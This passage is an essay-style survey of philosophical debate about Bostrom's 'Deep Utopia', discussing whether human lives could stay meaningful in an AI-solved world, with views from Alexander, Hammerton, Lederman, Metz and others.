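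Alexander gives religious examples, such as going to church on Easter or fasting on Yom Kippur, which a robot can't do on someone's behalf. An atheist might get something similar from honouring a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. This purpose is more secure than the Everest pledge, because a dead grandmother can't change her mind or be made happy with a brain implant instead.

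But Alexander asks what would happen to religion if vastly more intelligent people could work out which one, if any, was true. If the answer were atheism, he thinks religious practice could no longer play this role. If one religion turned out to be true, people would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church might become like doing their taxes. He also wonders how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or confess if they could edit the sinfulness out of themselves.

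How serious this is depends on why a person practises. A man who fasts only because he believes God commands it would lose his reason to fast if he learned that there was no God, but one who fasts because his family has done so for centuries would still have his. Certainty that God exists seems less of a threat than Alexander suggests, since many believers already feel certain and don't experience worship as paperwork. Prayer can also express thanks or praise. But a faith that consists in trusting without knowing could not continue once the believer knew that God exists.

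### Quiet values

Traditions belong to a larger group of reasons that Bostrom calls quiet or subtle values. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but can't be seen in bright sunlight. Pain, injustice and the need to earn a living now take up most of people's attention. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that if people dealt with all of these, they might begin to notice "a constellation of these subtler values".

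Many of these values are aesthetic in a broad sense. A painting's significance can depend on who made it, why and how, as well as on its appearance. Bostrom suggests that lives could become more like artworks in this respect. People would often have to do things themselves to give a life or a friendship a certain shape.

The first part of the idea is easy to believe. Parents with a child in hospital don't worry about whether the family still sings the old songs at New Year, and they are right not to. Bostrom also says that it would make sense to care more about such things once the emergencies were over, just as pupils widen in the dark. That is harder to assess, because a weak reason doesn't become stronger when competing reasons disappear. By Bostrom's account, many of these values are also more or less unclear to people now, so nobody can say how much they would add up to.

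Life & Letters (2026) quotes a related reassurance from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting. They would have been wrong, but their descendants had other practical needs, such as running farms and feeding children. People in a solved world would have no practical needs, so they would have to rely much more on quiet values.

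### Zones without the technology

Alexander's favorite proposal gets only a few passing references in the book. People could set aside zones where the technology doesn't operate. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could not call on nanobots to carry her home, and she might die. Someone who thinks climbing Everest counts only if it is dangerous could then climb it at real risk.

The difficulty comes when the climber, injured in the crevasse, shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be rescued. Alexander says people would need to agree on an arrangement beforehand, perhaps a safe word. He leaves open whether the law should allow zones without one.

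A safe word that always works would remove most of the risk. Without one, a society that could easily save her would have to let her die even as she begged for help. Climbers today accept that rescuers may not be able to reach them, but that doesn't mean they agree that rescuers who could easily come should stay away. One compromise would be to slow rescue down, so that help always set out but might take two days to arrive. That would keep some of the danger, but somebody would still have to decide to hold the faster rescuers back.

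The zones also provide less natural purpose than they seem to. The climber's need for shelter is real once she is on the mountain, but she went there to have such needs. Her purpose is therefore still artificial, like a golfer's, though the stakes are higher.

Alexander extends the idea to farms where people go hungry if the corn fails, and to a simulated life as Napoleon with little or no memory of utopia. Forgetting would make the needs feel natural, but the person would be mistaken about their own situation, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wanted a purpose that was not fake.

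He also notes that people would have to argue about whether to allow such zones, and that politics might be a source of meaning in utopia. Machines could presumably give better advice on the question, so people would have a role only if they cared about making the decision themselves.

### The case against retreating to games

*All Play and No Work?* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Ethics*, discusses work that people value for its own sake, such as scientific and philosophical research and making art. It argues that AI threatens this work in two ways. If machines can do it more efficiently, people will have less incentive to do it, and humanity could lose many of its skills. Even if people carry on, the mere existence of the machines would undermine the meaning and value of what they do. The paper calls this problem existential unemployment and considers it harder to solve than the automation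 of work that is only a means to something else.

People still enjoy chess although computers play it far better, but this doesn't contradict the second claim, because chess players never hoped to add to the world's knowledge. A mathematician often does hope to, and if a machine could produce her proof in a minute, her ten years of effort contribute very little. She could treat mathematics as a game, which is roughly what Suits and Danaher recommend, but *All Play and No Work?* rejects that retreat. She would complain that a hobby doesn't give her what she wanted, which was to find something out for everyone.

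Of Bostrom's five defences, this argument applies most directly to artificial purpose. It also applies to autotelic activity such as research or art, because people who do these things for their own sake usually want to contribute something as well. It does not affect pleasure or most of experience texture, since a person can admire a theorem that somebody else proved. It also does not affect the wedding speech, which the couple want from their friend whatever a machine could write. But these exceptions may be little consolation to a scientist who can no longer discover anything.

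*All Play and No Work?* concludes that the threat to meaning and value gives us a reason to slow the development of AI, though other considerations could outweigh it. The reason is strongest for people alive now who have built their lives around research or art, since a delay could let them finish what they started. But other people would benefit from having AI sooner, including those with diseases it might help cure. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want a solved world, even before adding any positive value.

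## Whether life without needed effort can be meaningful

A person in a plastic world who found none of the five defences satisfying could still decide to stop minding. Bostrom uses the term "autopotency" for the power to change one's own mental states directly. With it, someone who felt bored or useless could remove the feeling, much as people now take a tablet for a headache.

People often describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and Alexander points out that utopians could also produce such states easily. His remaining worry is that they would feel happy and full of meaning while their feelings were "objectively wrong and contemptible".

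### Boredom and boringness

Boredom is a feeling, while boringness belongs to whatever causes the feeling. Autopotency could abolish boredom, but a dull life would still be dull.

Bostrom's example is Peer, a character in Egan's *Permutation City* who rewires his mind to take intense delight in carving furniture legs. He has made well over a hundred thousand of them, and the latest thrills him as much as the first. Peer isn't bored, but his life looks boring, and many people would say it has no meaning.

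In a line that Kirkus Reviews quotes, Bostrom writes that eliminating boredom would have an ethical drawback, because it would take us further from "the normative ideal that our attitudes should match reality". We expect people to grieve when a friend dies, and we would think less of someone who took a pill to enjoy the funeral. Peer's delight in a furniture leg is similarly out of proportion.

People might be able to avoid some of this loss. One reader's notes in a Goodreads review of *Deep Utopia* describe replacing boredom with a signal that life has become monotonous. The signal wouldn't feel bad, but a person would notice it and could then do something else. Peer removed both the signal and the discomfort.

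It is harder to say what makes a life objectively interesting. Variety seems to matter, but how varied something is depends on the scale of space or time considered. In the same notes' example, a fascinating planet would make a dull universe if every other planet were a copy of it. Similarly, Peer eventually moves on to other passions, so his life is more varied over a thousand years than over any single year. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom suggests that even people who had stopped developing could live in something "like a living kaleidoscope", where the rules stay fixed but new patterns keep appearing.

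The Goodreads reader observes that many people alive today never make an important discovery that is new to humanity, and their lives still seem obviously worthwhile. This is relevant because somebody might demand more than variety from an interesting life, such as discoveries of this kind, which would eventually run out.

### Whether meaning depends on attitudes

Philosophers disagree about whether Peer's life is meaningful because they disagree about what meaning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) distinguishes subjectivism from objectivism. Subjectivists think meaning depends on a person's own attitudes, such as what they care about or want to achieve. Harry Frankfurt, for example, held that a life is meaningful to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. Peer cares enormously about furniture legs, so on this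 view his life is very meaningful.

Objectivists think that some things are worth doing regardless of how anyone feels about them, and that carving a hundred thousand unneeded furniture legs is not one of them. They usually argue by listing absurd projects, such as collecting a big ball of string or keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head. A few subjectivists accept that these could make a life meaningful. Susan Wolf combines the two views in the slogan "Meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Peer's work doesn't meet her condition because, although he is attracted to it, it isn't objectively attractive enough.

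Richard Taylor discussed a very similar case in 1970. He imagined that the gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever but also gave him a desire to roll stones. Taylor concluded that this would make Sisyphus's life meaningful, but by 1987 he had come to think that meaning required creativity.

If subjectivism is right, deep redundancy hardly threatens meaning, since anyone with autopotency could quickly give themselves as much meaning as they liked. Some subjectivists try to exclude cases like Peer's by requiring a better kind of attitude, such as a considered judgement that one has good reason to value the activity. But Peer could install that judgement in himself too. It seems more likely that his case is a counterexample to subjectivism than a solution to the problem of meaning in utopia.

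### Metz's theory and Bostrom's reply

Bostrom therefore needs to know whether lives in a solved world could be meaningful on an objective theory. He mainly uses the theory of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. Metz holds, roughly, that a life gets its meaning from using one's reason in exceptional ways, especially to help others, discover truths and create art. He also thinks a life has more meaning if its bad stretches lead to better ones and if its story is original.

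According to Hammerton, Bostrom acknowledges that lives in deep utopia would lack one of the crucial ingredients of a meaningful life in Metz's theory. The theory requires that people be devoted to good things and that their devotion bring about something of value. People whose effort is never needed can no longer meet the second condition.

Effort may still produce something of value when it isn't needed. Suppose two strong swimmers see a child drowning and the nearer one pulls her out. The nearer swimmer saved her life, even though the other would have done so otherwise. A father in a solved world might likewise produce something of value by teaching his daughter to read, even though a machine was ready to teach her.

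The comparison only works if the father teaches as well as the machine, because it would be odd to say that a worse lesson added value to the world. A friend's wedding speech doesn't have this problem, because the couple want it from the friend. So people could still produce some value, but mostly where somebody cares who does the task.

Bostrom himself replies that people could orient themselves towards the good without producing any. They could be virtuous, and love and appreciate the good things around them. Deep utopia would give them better opportunities to do this than we have now, and he asks why doing so wouldn't be enough to make their lives meaningful.

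One answer is that meaning requires doing something. Most objective theories include this requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although deliberating or seeing something in a certain way can count as doing. Listening closely to a piece of music might therefore qualify. Some philosophers have recently questioned the requirement, arguing that being loved can give a life some meaning, and Scripter has argued similarly about rest.

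A harder case for Bostrom involves two equally good people. One spends forty years as a doctor in a poor district. The other would gladly have done the same, but lives in a utopia where nobody falls ill. The utopian has done nothing wrong and may love the good just as much. But the doctor has cured thousands of people, and it is hard to believe that this adds no meaning to her life. Bostrom can still say that the utopian's life is meaningful enough, but it is harder for him to say that it lacks nothing.

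### Encompassing transcendental purpose

Bostrom goes on to offer a theory that he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Some readers have taken it for Metz's, but Hammerton describes it as Bostrom's own, built from familiar elements of other theories. In the wording that a Goodreads reader gives, a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it meets three conditions:

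1. The purpose is encompassing for that person. Roughly, it takes up a lot of their time and energy and organises much of the rest of their life.
2. The person has strong reason to embrace it. It isn't enough that they happen to want to.
3. The reason comes from "a context of justification that is external to" the person's "mundane existence". This is what makes the purpose transcendental.

A nun who gives her life to God is the clearest example. Her vocation governs what she does from morning to night. If God exists and has called her, she has a very strong reason to follow it that doesn't come from her everyday concerns. If God does not exist, her vocation still governs her whole day, but she lacks the reason she thinks she has.

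Hammerton says that a meaningful life could come from virtuously loving and appreciating the good, so the theory doesn't require anyone to produce it. "Purpose" must then have a wider sense than in the definition Bostrom gave Clearer Thinking, which requires sustained effort. Learning to love the good is hard work for us, but with autopotency it might take no more effort than Peer needed to love furniture legs. The result would still be better than Peer's, because the person would love something that deserved it.

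To see how the conditions apply, imagine a woman in a solved world who isn't religious but sings in a choir that has performed the same sacred music for six hundred years. She rehearses most mornings, trains new singers and has made nearly all her friends there, so the choir is encompassing for now, though it might not be after ten thousand years.

She has real reasons to embrace it. The music is beautiful, and generations of singers kept it going in the hope that other people would do so after them. Machines could sing it better, but they couldn't fulfill that hope on her behalf. How strong these reasons are depends on how much the quiet values matter, and Bostrom's account was already uncertain on that point.

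The condition about mundane existence is the hardest to apply. If "mundane" means her own daily comforts and ambitions, she meets the condition, because the tradition began long before she was born and its claim on her does not depend on her mood. If it means the whole natural world, neither she nor any other atheist meets it. The first reading makes the theory much more useful in a solved world, but it also makes the condition easier to satisfy and would disappoint someone who wanted life to have a cosmic point.

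Peer's carving is even more encompassing than her singing, but he has no strong reason to do it and nothing outside his life calls for it. The contented aristocrat of the previous section fails differently, because tea, snooker and Jane Austen don't form a single purpose. His life could be excellent without being meaningful in this sense.

The singer won't change history, and some people demand a unique or interesting contribution. Alexander replies that most of us don't make one now, that we are "just sort of getting by", and that utopians could do the same in constant bliss. This is a fair reply to anyone who says such lives aren't worth living. But it doesn't show that nothing would be lost, because even people who never make a great contribution may care about living in a world where somebody can.

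### Weighing meaning against pleasure

Hammerton thinks Bostrom's discussion is effective as an exploration but leaves two important things undone. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might compensate for a shortage of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning. Suppose someone offered the singer ten times as much pleasure if she gave up the choir and never took up anything like it. She would need such an explanation to know whether she should accept.

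Bostrom also doesn't systematically defend his theory against its rivals. He shows that utopian lives could be highly meaningful on at least one plausible theory. But philosophers who think meaning comes from improving the world would rate the singer's life much lower, and Bostrom gives them little reason to change their minds. Hammerton grants that Bostrom may never have meant to go so far into the theory of value.

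Hammerton also expects many readers to wonder why they should care, since a shortage of meaning among post-humans will seem like a low priority at present. The book answers this worry only in its opening pages, before readers know what it will go on to discuss.

Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom should have made more of the Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, because they offer a stronger argument than his main ones. It is a different kind of argument, since Bostrom mostly tries to find purposes for people who want them, whereas someone from one of these traditions could deny that they need any.

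Like Peer's solution, this changes the person's attitude and leaves the life as it was. But a Buddhist, for example, would say that detachment is the correct attitude, reached by seeing things as they are. If that is true, giving up the desire for purpose brings a person's attitudes closer to reality; otherwise, they have merely talked themselves out of wanting something good. The argument could be as strong as the reviewer thinks, but it needs a defence of detachment that neither the review nor, apparently, the book provides.

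### Lederman on what people would lose

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman writes about this loss as someone who expects to suffer it. He describes regular fits of dread at the thought that machines will one day do all of our work, including his. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do. Discoveries are scarce, because nobody can be first to reach a place someone has already reached. Robert Falcon Scott got to the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated.

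Lederman rejects the view that the end of human discovery would be an irreparable loss, though he used to feel its pull. He asks us to suppose that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. We wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, he argues, because Fleming still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that what matters about a discovery is the joy and understanding it brings and the problems it solves.

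The example shows that being first isn't what matters. It is less reassuring about redundancy, because Fleming's patients needed him and the alien's penicillin was no use to them. In a solved world, pharmacies would already have penicillin. A researcher who rediscovered it could have the joy and the understanding, but wouldn't save anyone.

Lederman sees this, and thinks the loss would be of what he calls service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs. He thinks service is good in itself, so a world without it would lack something of value. But he denies that such a world would be worse overall, because most work is bad for the people who do it, and love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for the loss. He also finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of other people's diseases because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero".

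He still thinks grief would be reasonable. He compares this to his in-laws' valley in the Italian Alps, where young people no longer speak the local dialects, which have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut-flour porridge. Even the old people, who remember not being sure of a meal, don't want to go back fifty years, but they have lost something and are right to mourn it.

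So Lederman is closer to Bostrom than his dread suggests. He even thinks people would keep one real purpose, the work of becoming themselves. He compares creating a character, with its own kind of patience, humour and taste, to making a work of art. Autopotency would complicate this. Someone who could become patient in a second would no longer have to work at it, but would still have to decide what sort of person to be.

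Lederman's strongest point against the optimists concerns people who were never going to make a great discovery. He says his own work is in a backwater, but he understands enough of what the leading thinkers do to feel part of a joint effort to advance knowledge. He doubts he could feel this about a superintelligence's projects, which might be as incomprehensible to him as ours are to a cockroach. Alexander's observation that most people don't revolutionise anything doesn't answer this, because people can take part in a project without leading it, but would find that much harder if they couldn't follow it.

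Mathematicians are already debating a similar question. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected to companies using them as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. He wrote that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does with some human proofs.

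The distinction helps with Lederman's worry, because people still have to understand a theorem for themselves after a machine has proved it. Lederman agrees that some truths are worth understanding even if someone else discovered them first. But Nguyen's village is needed only while machines are bad at explaining their results. At technological maturity, machines would presumably be excellent teachers, and people would study mathematics for their own benefit without adding anything to it. Lederman hopes that future people will enjoy this, but he finds little consolation in it himself because he was trained to produce knowledge rather than just learn it.

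### The missing conclusion

Bostrom's book doesn't give his final view on these questions. The dean stops the last lecture before Bostrom has said what the meaning of life is. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, quotes a reviewer who complains that Bostrom leaves the question unanswered "with an abrupt oops, out of time on page 427", and that the book surveys possible answers more than it attempts the harder task of making specific predictions. Hammerton calls the lack of a conventional conclusion "especially jarring".

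Part of the complaint is unfair under Bostrom's theory, which defines meaning for a particular person's life. A purpose that is encompassing for a nun may not be for a mathematician. His last lecture could therefore state the conditions that an answer has to meet, but it could not give one answer that fit every listener.

Bostrom wants the book to prepare the people who may have to choose humanity's future, so he didn't set out to give readers a conclusion. He told Clearer Thinking that those people's answers could depend heavily on their attitude, and he doesn't want them to fall back on a ready-made thought or their mood at the time. He hopes the book will leave them generous, open-minded and playful.

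That explains the jokes, the fables and the refusal to argue for a thesis. It is a weaker defence against Hammerton, because people choosing a future would have to decide how much meaning, if any, to give up for how much pleasure. Bostrom could have told them how he would weigh the two and still left the decision to them.
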